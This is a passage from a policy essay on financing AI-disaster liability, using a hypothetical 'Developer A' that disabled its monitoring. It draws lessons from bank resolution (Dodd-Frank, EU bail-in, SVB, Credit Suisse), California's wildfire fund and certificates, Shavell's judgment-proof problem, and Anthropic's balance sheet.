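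Developer A might also argue that the state had accepted the risk by charging more for it, and so had no right to recourse. Germany's one-month deadline for cancelling after an increase in risk gives some support to this kind of argument. The statute should therefore state that a surcharge is a penalty for the breach and does not permit the developer to continue it.

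## Putting losses on shareholders while protecting claimants, as in bank resolution

If a disaster happens before any sanction has worked, Developer A will probably be insolvent, and somebody must decide what happens to the company. Hospitals and software firms may rely on its models constantly, so closing it would harm them too. A rescue could leave its owners in place even though the company had switched off its monitoring.

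Governments faced the same choice with banks in 2008, and many later gave regulators a procedure called resolution. An authority takes over a failing firm, keeps its essential services running and allocates its losses, starting with the shareholders. The case for treating an AI developer this way is that its owners can lose their entire investment while its customers keep the service and its victims keep their claims.

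Ordinary bankruptcy law can do part of this. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, an insolvent company can keep operating while a court supervises a plan for its debts, and its shareholders often end up with nothing. But the existing managers usually stay in charge, and the creditors may bargain for months. The procedure is also mainly for settling debts, so nobody is responsible for keeping a dangerous model secure.

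### How an authority resolves a bank

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets out the American procedure for resolving the largest financial companies, as a fallback for when bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains that, for a banking group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend using the procedure. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find, among other things, that the company is in default or in danger of it and that no private solution is available. If the company's directors object, a court has 24 hours to review the decision and may consider only whether the company is failing and whether it is a financial company.

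The FDIC then takes control of all the company's assets, ideally late on a Friday so that it has a weekend to prepare. It charters a new company, called a bridge, and moves almost all the assets into it. The shares and most unsecured debts stay in the old company. On Monday the subsidiaries open as usual under a new board and chief executive. The Treasury can lend to the bridge if private lenders will not.

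Suppose a banking group has $88 billion of assets after heavy losses and owes $95 billion, including $20 billion of unsecured bonds. The FDIC moves the assets and the other $75 billion of debts to the bridge, which is then worth $13 billion. The bondholders receive new securities worth $13 billion, or 65 cents on the dollar, and the old shareholders receive nothing. The FDIC expects the process to take nine months or longer.

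The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) also provides for bridge institutions, but its best-known tool is bail-in. The authority cancels some of the bank's debts or converts them into shares, and the bank can carry on as the same company. Shareholders lose first, then holders of bonds designed to absorb losses, then other unsecured creditors. Insured deposits and secured debts are exempt.

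Europe also has bank-financed resolution funds. Before such a fund may help absorb losses, shareholders and creditors must contribute at least 8% of the bank's total liabilities and own funds, according to the rule quoted in the European Banking Authority's *Application of 8% requirement to group resolution*. For a bank with a €100 billion balance sheet, shareholders and creditors would have to bear at least €8 billion. The fund could then normally contribute up to another 5%, or €5 billion.

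Under both systems, no creditor may do worse than in a liquidation. If a liquidator would have paid a bondholder 40 cents on the dollar, the authority must leave her with at least that much or compensate her for the difference. The authority can therefore act before creditors agree, but it cannot make one creditor pay for a rescue that benefits the others.

Nobody has yet tried the American procedure on one of the country's biggest banks. In 2024 the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, conceded that "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" until the agency succeeds (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The two best-known bank failures of 2023 are evidence of how authorities behave under pressure, but neither followed this procedure.

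### Silicon Valley Bank's depositors

When Silicon Valley Bank closed on Friday 10 March 2023, deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had promised to pay every depositor in full. They relied on an emergency exception in the older law on insured banks, which the FDIC compares to the Title II process. The promise did not cover shareholders or some unsecured bondholders, and senior managers lost their jobs. The FDIC ran the business through a bridge bank and sold most of it to First Citizens about two weeks later.

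Other banks paid to protect the uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost at $16.3 billion and decided to collect it over two years, charging each bank about 0.134% a year of its uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would owe about $134 million a year.

The owners lost their investment while the customers kept their money and their accounts, which is the aim of resolution. But most of the people who benefited could have protected themselves. A company with $10 million in one bank could have spread it over several, or asked about the bank's finances. If a government pays depositors beyond the advertised limit within two days, it is hard to believe it would leave the strangers harmed by Developer A with a quarter of their losses. The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors therefore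 supports Trout's point that governments cannot credibly threaten to withhold relief.

### Credit Suisse's bondholders

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse. The shareholders received SFr3 billion, according to Family Wealth Report. But the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about SFr16.5 billion. These were additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which banks issue to absorb losses in a crisis. Their holders argued that the shareholders should have lost their money first.

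About 3,000 holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds appealed against the order by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, to write the bonds off. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains why the court revoked the order in a lead case in October 2025. The bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after a defined event, and the court held that this event had not occurred because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. The state had supported the bank's supply of cash, not its capital. No statute clearly gave FINMA the power to order the write-off. The government had added that power to an emergency ordinance on the day of the write-off, but the court found the provision unconstitutional.

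The court has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds are still worthless. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). In July 2026, an American appeal court rejected a separate claim of about $370 million against Switzerland because it had acted as a regulator and so had immunity. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* also reports that Japanese investors have begun an arbitration claim.

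The government may still win the bond case. In September 2026, Switzerland's Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse managers' bonuses, which a lower court had also found unlawful. But the bonus decision rested on an article of the banking act, and Cash's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* reports that when the government proposed that article, it said bonuses could be cancelled outright. The bond order relied partly on a rule written the day the order was issued. Switzerland published new rules in October 2025 that put AT1 bondholders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025).

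If the bondholders win, someone may have to compensate them. An investor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) doubted that either UBS or the taxpayer would pay. An AI scheme that cancelled bonds to help people in greater need could face the same problem. If the state cancelled Developer A's bonds, distributed the savings to victims and lost in court three years later, it could hardly ask the victims to return the money.

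An opinion article in American Banker, *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, argues that both rescues show governments have not solved the problem of banks that are too big to fail. That is fair as far as public support goes, since Switzerland also offered UBS a SFr9 billion guarantee against losses. But Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders were not rescued, and a state can make owners lose first without ending all public support.

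### Why an AI developer is harder to resolve

Resolution protects depositors because the law ranks them ahead of other creditors or lets the authority move their accounts to the bridge bank. But people with damages claims usually rank as ordinary unsecured creditors alongside the bondholders, and under the American procedure most such debts stay with the old company. If a legislature copied bank resolution without changing the ranking, it would protect Developer A's customers but make its victims share the losses.

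The state's own claims could make this worse, because Title II ranks money owed to the United States ahead of ordinary unsecured debts. In the earlier version, the state guarantees only $15 billion and the victims must claim the other $15 billion from Developer A. If the state's right of recourse ranked first, the state would take the company's entire $9 billion. The victims would receive only the guaranteed $15 billion, instead of the $18.75 billion they receive when everyone ranks equally.

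The European 8% threshold does not suit AI either. Banks usually lose a small fraction of their balance sheets, whereas an AI disaster could cost several times what the developer owns. If Developer A's balance sheet were $9 billion, 8% would be $720 million, or 2.4% of the loss. Under the European rule, the fund also cannot pay until others have contributed, but victims of an AI disaster should not have to wait while an authority calculates what the shareholders have lost.

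Keeping the services running may use up the money that claimants need. A bank's branches and payment systems usually earn some money, but many AI developers spend more than they earn. If the bridge lost $500 million a month for nine months, it would consume $4.5 billion, half of Developer A's assets. The authority would therefore have to choose which services to continue. The European Union defines a bank's critical functions as those whose loss would disrupt essential services or financial stability, with particular regard to how easily customers could find a substitute. On that test, the authority might keep a hospital's existing system running but immediately stop training new models.

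It might also have to switch off the service that customers want. A bank's bad loans do not make its payment system dangerous, but Developer A's agents have just caused $30 billion of damage. The bridge should run them only if monitoring works and someone understands what went wrong. If the agents stay off, resolution could still give customers a few weeks to move to another supplier.

Staffing the bridge would also be difficult. The FDIC plans to keep most of a failed company's employees, apart from those responsible for the failure, and maintains a list of people qualified to run a bridge. But AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, which resolution would make worthless, and rivals would be eager to hire them. Within days of the board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The bridge could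 offer cash to the people it needed, but that money would come out of the same $9 billion unless the state lent it. Most people qualified to run a frontier developer also already work for a competitor.

The authority must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. An employee or intruder could copy the files containing them before the authority has taken control of access. An administrator who sought only the highest price might sell the weights to a buyer with weak security. The plausible buyers are mostly other large developers, so a quick sale could also reduce competition, much as UBS's purchase of Credit Suisse left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two.

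### Changes to the law

A legislature would first have to extend resolution to AI developers, because Title II applies only to financial companies and the European directive only to banks, investment firms and related groups. The statute should name the authority in charge and define what triggers resolution. Damages may remain in dispute for years, so an independent valuer could quickly estimate the developer's liabilities, with compensation for owners or creditors if the estimate proved too high. For example, suppose there were no insurance and the courts eventually set damages at $2 billion. Developer A's $9 billion would have covered the damages and its bonds with $1 billion left over, which should go to its shareholders.

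Creditors must not do worse in resolution than they would in liquidation, so the new ranking must apply in ordinary insolvency too. Developer A's bondholders would receive $1.5 billion in a liquidation under present law. If the authority cancelled their bonds for the victims' benefit, it would owe them $1.5 billion in compensation, and whoever paid that compensation would bear the cost of the victims' gain. If the law already ranked bonds behind damages claims when investors bought the bonds, the bondholders would receive nothing in a liquidation either and would be owed no compensation.

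Lenders would probably respond by asking for collateral, such as a developer's chips or data centres. Secured creditors have first claim on their collateral. If all $6 billion of Developer A's bonds were fully secured, only $3 billion would remain for damages claims, less than half of what the victims would get if the law had never changed. The statute would therefore have to rank damages claims ahead of secured loans, or limit how much of its property a developer could pledge. Either rule would make borrowing more expensive.

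American rules restrict the mass termination of certain financial contracts when a bank enters resolution. An AI statute would similarly need to stop cloud providers and chip lessors from cancelling their contracts merely because the developer had failed, as long as the bridge kept paying them. Courts could review the takeover afterwards, but they should award compensation rather than try to return a business that the authority had already sold.

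The time limits would need adjusting too. The FDIC expects to give creditors 90 days to file claims, and aims to decide each one within 180 days of filing. A bondholder knows on the first day what she is owed, but a business might not discover an agent's malicious code until a year later, so part of the money should stay in reserve for late claims.

Developers should also plan for their own failure. Large American financial companies already submit such plans, and must revise any that regulators jointly find not credible, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. A developer's plan could list who has access to the weights, which customers could not switch suppliers quickly and how much cash the critical services need each month. Such plans may still have flaws, as regulators found shortcomings in those of four of the five largest American banks, American Banker reports.

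### Developer A in resolution

Writing off Developer A's $6 billion of bonds would raise the recovery on damages claims from 25 to 30 cents on the dollar, because bondholders would no longer share in the $9 billion it has. The write-off would not bring in any cash, so Developer A would still be $21 billion short of the $30 billion it owes in damages. A failing bank, by contrast, can recover after a bail-in because its losses are usually smaller than the debts that the authority can cancel.

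The table leaves out the costs of running the bridge. The shareholders receive nothing in any row.

| Cover and ranking of bonds | Victims receive | Payers recover | Payers' net cost | Bondholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover refused, bonds rank equally | $7.5 billion | $0 | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| Cover refused, bonds rank behind damages | $9 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cover pays with recourse, bonds rank equally | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
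| Cover pays with recourse, bonds rank behind damages | $30 billion | $9 billion | $21 billion | $0 |
| Cover pays with recourse, bonds fully secured | $30 billion | $3 billion | $27 billion | $6 billion |

Victims' compensation depends much more on whether the insurer, the pool and the state pay than on resolution. If all three refuse, resolution adds $1.5 billion to what victims receive, whereas paying first adds $22.5 billion. If they pay in full, the extra $1.5 billion from resolution goes to them rather than to victims.

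A legislature could reserve the higher ranking for victims and let the payers share equally with bondholders. This would matter if cover were incomplete. If the guarantee were only $15 billion, for example, the victims would have first claim on Developer A's $9 billion and receive $24 billion in total. This ranking seems fairer than giving an insurer the same priority as the people it agreed to cover, because the insurer charged a premium for the risk.

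### Does wiping out the owners deter anyone?

Critics can object that resolution punishes shareholders too late. Once Developer A owes $36 billion and has $9 billion, its shares would be worthless in a liquidation, so resolution takes nothing more from the shareholders. Resolution also has the same weaknesses as refusing cover. The owners lose no more in a larger disaster, and they may ignore the risk of an unlikely one.

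The objection is right if the alternative is liquidation, but a state that depended on Developer A might instead leave the owners in place and let the company repay its debts out of future profits. Suppose the $9 billion is an average that reflects a 3% chance that the business will be worth $106 billion and a 97% chance that it will be worth $6 billion. After repaying $36 billion in the good outcome, the owners would keep $70 billion. A 3% chance of that is worth $2.1 billion to them now, so the disaster would have cost them only $0.9 billion of their original $3 billion.

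Resolution would transfer that chance to the claimants. It would also remove owners who might want to release a risky model in the hope of a huge profit because they have little left to lose. At the earlier 2% yearly risk, a breach would cost the shareholders an expected $18 million a year if the state let them stay, and resolution would raise that to the full $60 million. That is less than the $100 million the company might save, so the critics are right that resolution alone would not be enough.

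Lenders who checked the monitoring could supply some of the missing pressure. If their bonds ranked behind damages claims, a breach would expose them to an expected loss of $120 million a year, compared with $90 million if the bonds ranked equally with those claims. But a lender that bought a ten-year bond before the breach cannot respond to the breach unless its contract lets it raise the interest rate or demand repayment when the monitoring stops.

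Penalties for executives would reach the people who decide whether to comply. Title II bars the bridge company from retaining directors and officers who were responsible for the failure, and lets the FDIC reclaim pay from senior executives who were substantially responsible. The Credit Suisse bonus cuts were milder. According to the Swiss financial news outlet Cash, the affected managers lost an average of SFr68,000 and kept cash pay that averaged about SFr1.4 million in their last year. A penalty of that size would do little to deter an executive deciding whether to save $100 million on monitoring, so an AI statute would need to put several years of pay at risk.

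## California's wildfire fund: a safety certificate, payment first and capped repayment

Bank resolution keeps an essential service running by removing the firm's owners. California depends on its electric utilities just as heavily but has left their owners in place. Since 2019 it has had a fund to pay for damage from fires started by power lines. A utility that behaved imprudently must repay the fund, but normally only up to a cap.

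California utilities must pay for fires their equipment ignites even if they were not negligent, according to Boston 25 News' *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms*. PG&E, the state's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy after several such fires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Credit agencies warned that Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric could follow, according to Chris Holden's *I Wrote the Law That Was Supposed to Protect Altadena* (2026). Holden, then a state legislator, wrote a law in response, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019).

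### Who pays into the fund

The fund covers damages claims above a utility's own insurance. Milbank's *California Enacts Landmark Law to Fund Future Utility Wildfire Liabilities* (2019) puts its size at up to $21 billion. Customers contribute through a charge on their monthly bills, and the utilities make an initial contribution and then yearly ones. Under the current statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 3292*, the utilities may not pass these contributions on to customers. The California Earthquake Authority, a public body, administers the fund and should use the utilities' money before the customers' where practicable.

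PG&E was still bankrupt in 2019, so it had to meet extra conditions to join the fund. It needed a court-approved plan that provided for the fire victims it already owed, and the state's utilities commission had to accept its new governance in light of its safety record. For fires before it left bankruptcy, the fund would pay no more than 40% of a claim.

### The annual safety certificate

A separate regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, must issue a safety certificate to any utility that documents that it meets seven requirements, according to Counsel Stack's text of section 8389. The utility must have an approved wildfire prevention plan and be carrying it out. It must agree to follow the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment, set up a board safety committee and report to regulators at board level. The last two requirements concern executive pay, which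 must reward safety.

A certificate lasts 12 months. If the utility applies for the next one before then, the old one stays valid until the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety decides. The office's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* warns that a certificate does not show that a utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires, or even that it fully complies with its own plan. The law provides no process for revoking a certificate, so a utility that qualified in December and stopped inspecting its lines in January would keep its certificate for the rest of the year.

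Section 3292 does not require a utility to earn a safety certificate before it can use the fund, although Holden describes the certificate as a requirement. The fund can therefore pay claims against a utility that has no certificate, but that utility loses protection when the state later asks for the money back.

### How the fund pays and recovers its money

After a fire, victims claim compensation from the utility, which settles with them or loses in court. Once its insurance runs out, the utility asks the fund's administrator for money. The administrator checks that each settlement reflects reasonable business judgement and releases the money to the utility, which pays the claimant. Home insurers that have compensated their own customers can claim too, and the administrator will normally approve settlements with them for 40% or less of what they claimed.

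The utilities commission reviews the company's conduct only after the fund has paid. If the company acted prudently, it repays nothing. If it was wholly or partly imprudent, it must repay the corresponding share, as the California Wildfire Fund's *participating utility companies* sets out, within six months of the commission's decision.

In this review, the commission presumes that a utility with a certificate acted reasonably unless someone raises "serious doubt" about its conduct. Without a certificate, the utility has to prove that it did. The law-firm post *How Does AB-1054 Work?* explains this difference but wrongly equates serious doubt with wilful disregard of safety, which is separate and much harder to show.

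The cap is 20% of the shareholders' investment in the utility's transmission and distribution network, as regulators value it. A utility with $20 billion of such investment would owe at most $4 billion. The cap covers all fires within a three-year window, so if that utility already owed $1 billion for an earlier fire in the window, it would owe at most $3 billion for the next, even if the commission found that its imprudence caused $10 billion of the fund's payments.

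A utility loses the cap if it had no valid certificate on the day the fire started, or if the administrator finds that the conduct behind the fire amounted to "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others". The cap also lasts only as long as the fund does, and the administrator must terminate the fund when its resources run out.

### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire broke out near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. Edison says its equipment probably helped start the fire but has not accepted legal responsibility. According to KESQ's *SCE's wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims* (2026), estimates of the total cost run as high as $45 billion. That is more than twice the fund's intended size. The fund could pay much less, because insurers settle at a discount and some losses may never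 lead to a valid claim.

Southern California Edison opened a voluntary compensation programme in October 2025. By 29 July 2026 it had offered more than $775 million and paid more than $375 million to about 2,400 claimants, according to its *Nine Months In, Interest Continues in SCE's Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program* (2026). The first $1 billion of compensation comes from insurance that customers financed, so the fund had probably paid little or nothing for the fire by then.

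Claimants who accept an offer give up the right to sue. Consumer advocates and victims' lawyers told KESQ that the offers may cover only 53% to 73% of the cost of rebuilding, which would leave the owner of a house that costs $1 million to rebuild between $270,000 and $470,000 short. CBS News' *SoCal Edison pays Eaton Fire victims more than $314 million* reports that Edison surveyed 120 people it had paid and found that 82% viewed the programme favourably, but the survey excluded people who rejected their offers.

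Most victims seem to prefer the courts. Only a fraction of survivors use the programme, according to *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon and Morikawa, 2026). *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 38,000 plaintiffs had brought about 2,000 lawsuits against Edison and its parent company. The first test trial is due in January 2027, two years after the fire. A fund therefore does not guarantee quick payment if victims must first settle with the company that harmed them or defeat it in court.

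Edison held a valid certificate when the fire started, and Holden estimates that it would have to repay at most $4 billion. If the fund paid $15 billion and the commission judged all of it imprudent, Edison would repay $4 billion, or 27%, and the fund would bear the other $11 billion. A larger bill might exhaust the fund. If the administrator then terminated the fund, the wording of the statute suggests that Edison would lose its cap because of the size of the disaster, regardless of its own conduct. An AI statute should state whether a cap still applies once the money behind it runs out.

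### The 2025 amendments and the failed reform of 2026

Legislators passed Senate Bill 254 in September 2025 because they worried that Eaton claims would drain the fund. The law creates a second account of $18 billion, with $9 billion each from customers and shareholders, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy. The new account covers only fires starting after the law took effect, so it cannot pay Eaton victims. If the old fund runs out, a utility may finance the remaining 2025 claims through a fixed charge on its customers' bills, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law also extends the existing customer charge to 2045 and allows a further $3.9 billion in collections if necessary, the National Law Review reports.

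Shareholders also gave up income, because utilities may not earn a profit on their next $6 billion of spending on fire prevention. Edison International's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts Edison's share of that spending at $2.9 billion.

In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed reducing what utilities owe after a fire by barring home insurers from suing them for reimbursement and cutting what some victims could receive. Survivors protested outside his mansion, and critics called the plan a corporate bailout, the Los Angeles Times' *Facing protests, Newsom drops most of plan limiting utility wildfire liabilities* (2026) reports. He settled for a narrower bill with a faster payment scheme and a ban on bonuses for utility chief executives after fatal fires. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026) reports that this bill collapsed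 hours before the Assembly was due to vote on it.

One option in a study commissioned under SB 254 is close to public reinsurance. According to a hearing paper from the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the state would back the utilities' wildfire liability, and a self-insurance pool of utilities would bear part of the loss.

### Is the certificate too easy to obtain?

Utility Dive reported that regulators certified PG&E for 2020 despite problems their own inspectors had found and an investigation into its role in a fire that killed four people. PG&E received another certificate in early 2022, although the regulator acknowledged that the company had "additional work to complete", according to EWG's *California grants ‘safety’ certificate to PG&E* (2022). Campaigners called that certificate a "license to burn". All three large utilities qualified again in 2026, and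 there seems to be no public report of the regulator refusing any of them a certificate.

Holden's strongest example is Edison, which received its safety certificate less than a month before the Eaton fire. At the end of 2024, towers near where the fire started had 94 open work orders, nearly three dozen of which involved a risk of ignition. Holden now runs a group that represents fire victims, so he is not neutral, but he attributes the figures to Edison's own records, which the Los Angeles Times reviewed.

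He accuses the utilities commission of rubber-stamping certificates. The legislature is partly to blame, because it told the safety regulator that it "shall issue" a certificate once a utility supplies the documents. The regulator still has some room to object, because a utility must be carrying out its prevention plan and the regulator must audit any report it has reason to doubt.

The regulator does examine the plans themselves. In August 2025 it sent back Edison's plan for 2026 to 2028, citing ten critical issues. One was that Edison had promised less than it thought it could achieve (Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Revision Notice* (2025)). The regulator approved the revised plan in February 2026 and issued the certificate in March. But such a delay does a utility little harm, since its old certificate remains valid while its request is pending.

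### Does the cap shelter careless owners?

Holden also objects to the cap, because the damages could reach tens of billions of dollars and Edison would repay no more than $4 billion. He says Edison reported a profit of $4.5 billion in 2025, which is more than the maximum repayment, although that profit was three times the previous year's. Once a utility's expected repayment reaches the cap, a larger fire costs its shareholders nothing more unless the utility loses the cap.

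Defenders of the cap cite PG&E to argue that a single fire could bankrupt a utility that had to repay everything, and that lenders would charge all California utilities more in case they were next. Customers would pay the extra interest through their bills. For example, one more percentage point of interest on $30 billion of debt, spread across 5 million customer accounts, would add about $60 a year to each. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026) reports that Newsom's administration made a similar argument for reducing liability further, and that Newsom said victims must never again become unsecured creditors in a bankruptcy.

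Investors take the liability seriously. Utilities' share prices fell when the 2026 deal failed, according to California Political Review's *Newsom's signing saga is over* (2026), and Edison warns in its filing that agencies may downgrade its credit rating if legislators do not act. The cap was already in place, which suggests that a cap alone does not reassure investors who fear the fund will run out.

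The point about victims is weaker than it first appears. If repayment bankrupted the utility, the bankruptcy would hurt the fund and the lenders, but not the victims the fund had already paid. It would also endanger people still waiting for a settlement and the victims of the next fire.

The risk of bankruptcy therefore justifies some cap, but not necessarily one as low as 20% of equity. According to Consumer Watchdog, William Abrams, who speaks for a coalition of fire survivors, has proposed that utilities suspend their dividends and use shareholders' money to pay for fire damage. That would take more from shareholders without a sudden demand for cash that could bankrupt the company.

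The cap may also help explain why certificates are so easy to obtain. If a regulator refused one, the utility would face unlimited repayment after its next fire, and lenders would react at once. Refusal is therefore a drastic response to a backlog of repairs. A scheme for AI could instead raise the cap in steps as a developer's record worsened.

### Developer A with a $2 billion cap

Suppose a statute limited Developer A's repayment to $2 billion. After the insurer, the pool and the state had paid the victims, Developer A would owe those three payers $2 billion and its bondholders $6 billion. Its $9 billion in assets would cover the $8 billion total, so it would survive and repay the $2 billion in full.

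| Outcome | Victims receive | Payers recover | Payers' net cost | Bondholders receive | Shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A keeps the $2 billion cap | $30 billion | $2 billion | $28 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer A loses the cap | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 |

The cap costs the payers $5.5 billion, of which $4.5 billion goes to the bondholders and $1 billion to the shareholders. If the payers share the recovery in proportion, the state's net cost rises from $11.25 billion to $14 billion, and that of each of the four rivals rises from about $2.7 billion to about $3.4 billion. In return, Developer A keeps serving its customers and paying premiums. If those premiums came to $500 million a year, they would take 11 years to make up the $5.5 billion.

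Under California's rules, Developer A would probably keep the cap if it had obtained a certificate before it switched off its monitoring, because nobody could revoke the certificate. It would lose the cap only if the administrator found conscious or wilful disregard of safety, and the administrator would know that this finding would bankrupt the company. At the 2% risk used earlier, the owners' expected loss from the breach would be at most $40 million a year, compared with $60 million under full recourse. Both are less than the $100 million that the company might save. An AI certificate should therefore lapse, or the cap should rise, when a developer stops meeting the conditions.

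California's formula would also be hard to apply to AI developers. A utility's equity base consists largely of lines and equipment that regulators have already valued, and it changes slowly. A developer's value depends mostly on what investors expect. If investors valued Developer A at $100 billion in the year of the disaster, a 20% cap would be $20 billion, more than twice what the company had left, so the cap would not prevent its failure. If the law instead based the cap on the $3 billion of equity that remained afterwards, Developer A would repay only $600 million.

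### Monopolies, captive customers and known hazards

A utility can spread a large cost over customers who have little choice but to pay. Edison has about 5 million customer accounts, so, ignoring interest, it could raise $1 billion by charging each account $20 a year for ten years. A developer that added such a charge might lose customers to a competitor. The state could impose the charge on all developers' customers, but then the customers of careful companies would pay for Developer A's breach.

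California also controls how much its utilities may earn. In 2026 Newsom signed a bill that requires the utilities commission to consider lower profit rates on some investments. The state can therefore offer shareholders a cap on repayment and recover some of the cap's value by allowing them a lower return, but an AI regulator would not normally set developers' profits.

Finally, regulators know how power lines start fires. Electrical equipment caused nine of California's 20 most destructive wildfires, and an inspector can count the overdue repairs on a tower. The commission can compare a utility's conduct with decades of practice in clearing trees, replacing old parts and shutting off power in high winds. A commission deciding whether an AI developer acted prudently in releasing a new model would have far less past practice to use for comparison, and might have to rely on standards that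 developers wrote themselves.

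## Whether a developer could repay after a large loss

Developer A can repay less than a third of the $30 billion, and a company that cannot repay in full has less reason to prevent the disaster.

### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this loss of incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For example, a firm with $9 billion of assets, no debts and no insurance might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $30 billion loss. The public's expected loss is $300 million a year, but the firm can never pay more than $9 billion, so it expects to pay only $90 million a year. If a precaution costing $150 million a year would remove the risk, society would gain, but the firm would be $60 million a year worse off.

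Such a firm also has little reason to insure fully, since it would pay a fair premium of $300 million to avoid an expected cost of only $90 million. Debt makes the problem worse, because if the firm owes $6 billion to bondholders, its shareholders have only $3 billion to lose.

Shavell found that this problem weakens negligence rules less than strict liability. Suppose a precaution costs $60 million a year and halves the risk to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it would save the debt-free firm only $45 million a year, so the firm would not take it. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing even if a disaster happens, so the precaution would save it the full $90 million and the firm would take it.

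Recourse after a breach works much the same way, because a developer that kept the conditions repays nothing. It can deter a developer that could never repay the whole loss, as long as the shareholders' expected loss from the breach is greater than what the breach saves. In the earlier example, switching off the monitoring saved $100 million a year and left a 2% yearly chance of disaster. Full recourse would deter that breach if the shareholders had more than $5 billion to lose, but Developer A's shareholders have only $3 billion, so it would not deter them.

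### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic is far richer than Developer A. On 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments, according to prospectus passages thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

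Anthropic then listed its shares in November. It expected about $79.4 billion from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. These sums total about $237 billion, ignoring some fees and whatever the company has earned or spent since June.

Anthropic had borrowed little by comparison. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) puts the company's debt in June at $6.2 billion, in notes that Amazon can convert into shares. Anthropic has also arranged a $15 billion bank facility and may borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

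Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are much larger than its debts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About half is due by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

| Anthropic in late 2026 | Amount |
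|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments in June, plus new share capital | About $237 billion |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments due by 2030 | About $447.5 billion |
| All purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion |
| Market value after two days of trading | About $1.18 trillion |

Anthropic could repay $30 billion now with about an eighth of its cash, but it might not be able to a few years after a disaster. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If a disaster permanently halved that revenue, the company would take in roughly $140 billion by the end of 2030, which would bring the total with its existing cash to $377 billion. It would owe suppliers $447.5 billion over the same period, before paying any salaries or damages.

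Anthropic could probably renegotiate some of these contracts, but most of its cloud agreements are non-cancelable, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If the company failed, its suppliers and whoever had paid the victims would claim against the same assets. Suppose it had $200 billion left, owed $30 billion to those who had paid the victims and faced $450 billion in claims from suppliers. Each creditor would get about 42 cents on the dollar, so those who had paid the victims would recover $12.5 billion. If the suppliers had found other customers for two-thirds of the capacity and reduced their claims to match, everyone would be paid in full. The amount recovered from a rich developer could therefore depend on demand for resold computing capacity, which might be weak after an AI disaster.

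Speed matters for the same reason. Payers would get the developer's cash before its suppliers did if they collected within six months, as California's wildfire fund is supposed to, but they might recover very little if they first had to spend four years proving the breach.

### Why market value is a poor guide

Even a company worth $1.18 trillion might be unable to repay $30 billion after a disaster that cut its value. Market value is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and the company can use it only by selling new shares or borrowing against its prospects. At $1.18 trillion, Anthropic could raise $30 billion by selling about 2.5% of itself. If a disaster cut the value of the business to $59 billion before counting the $30 billion debt, new investors would want about half the company for the same sum. If the value fell below $30 billion, no sensible investor would provide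 the money.

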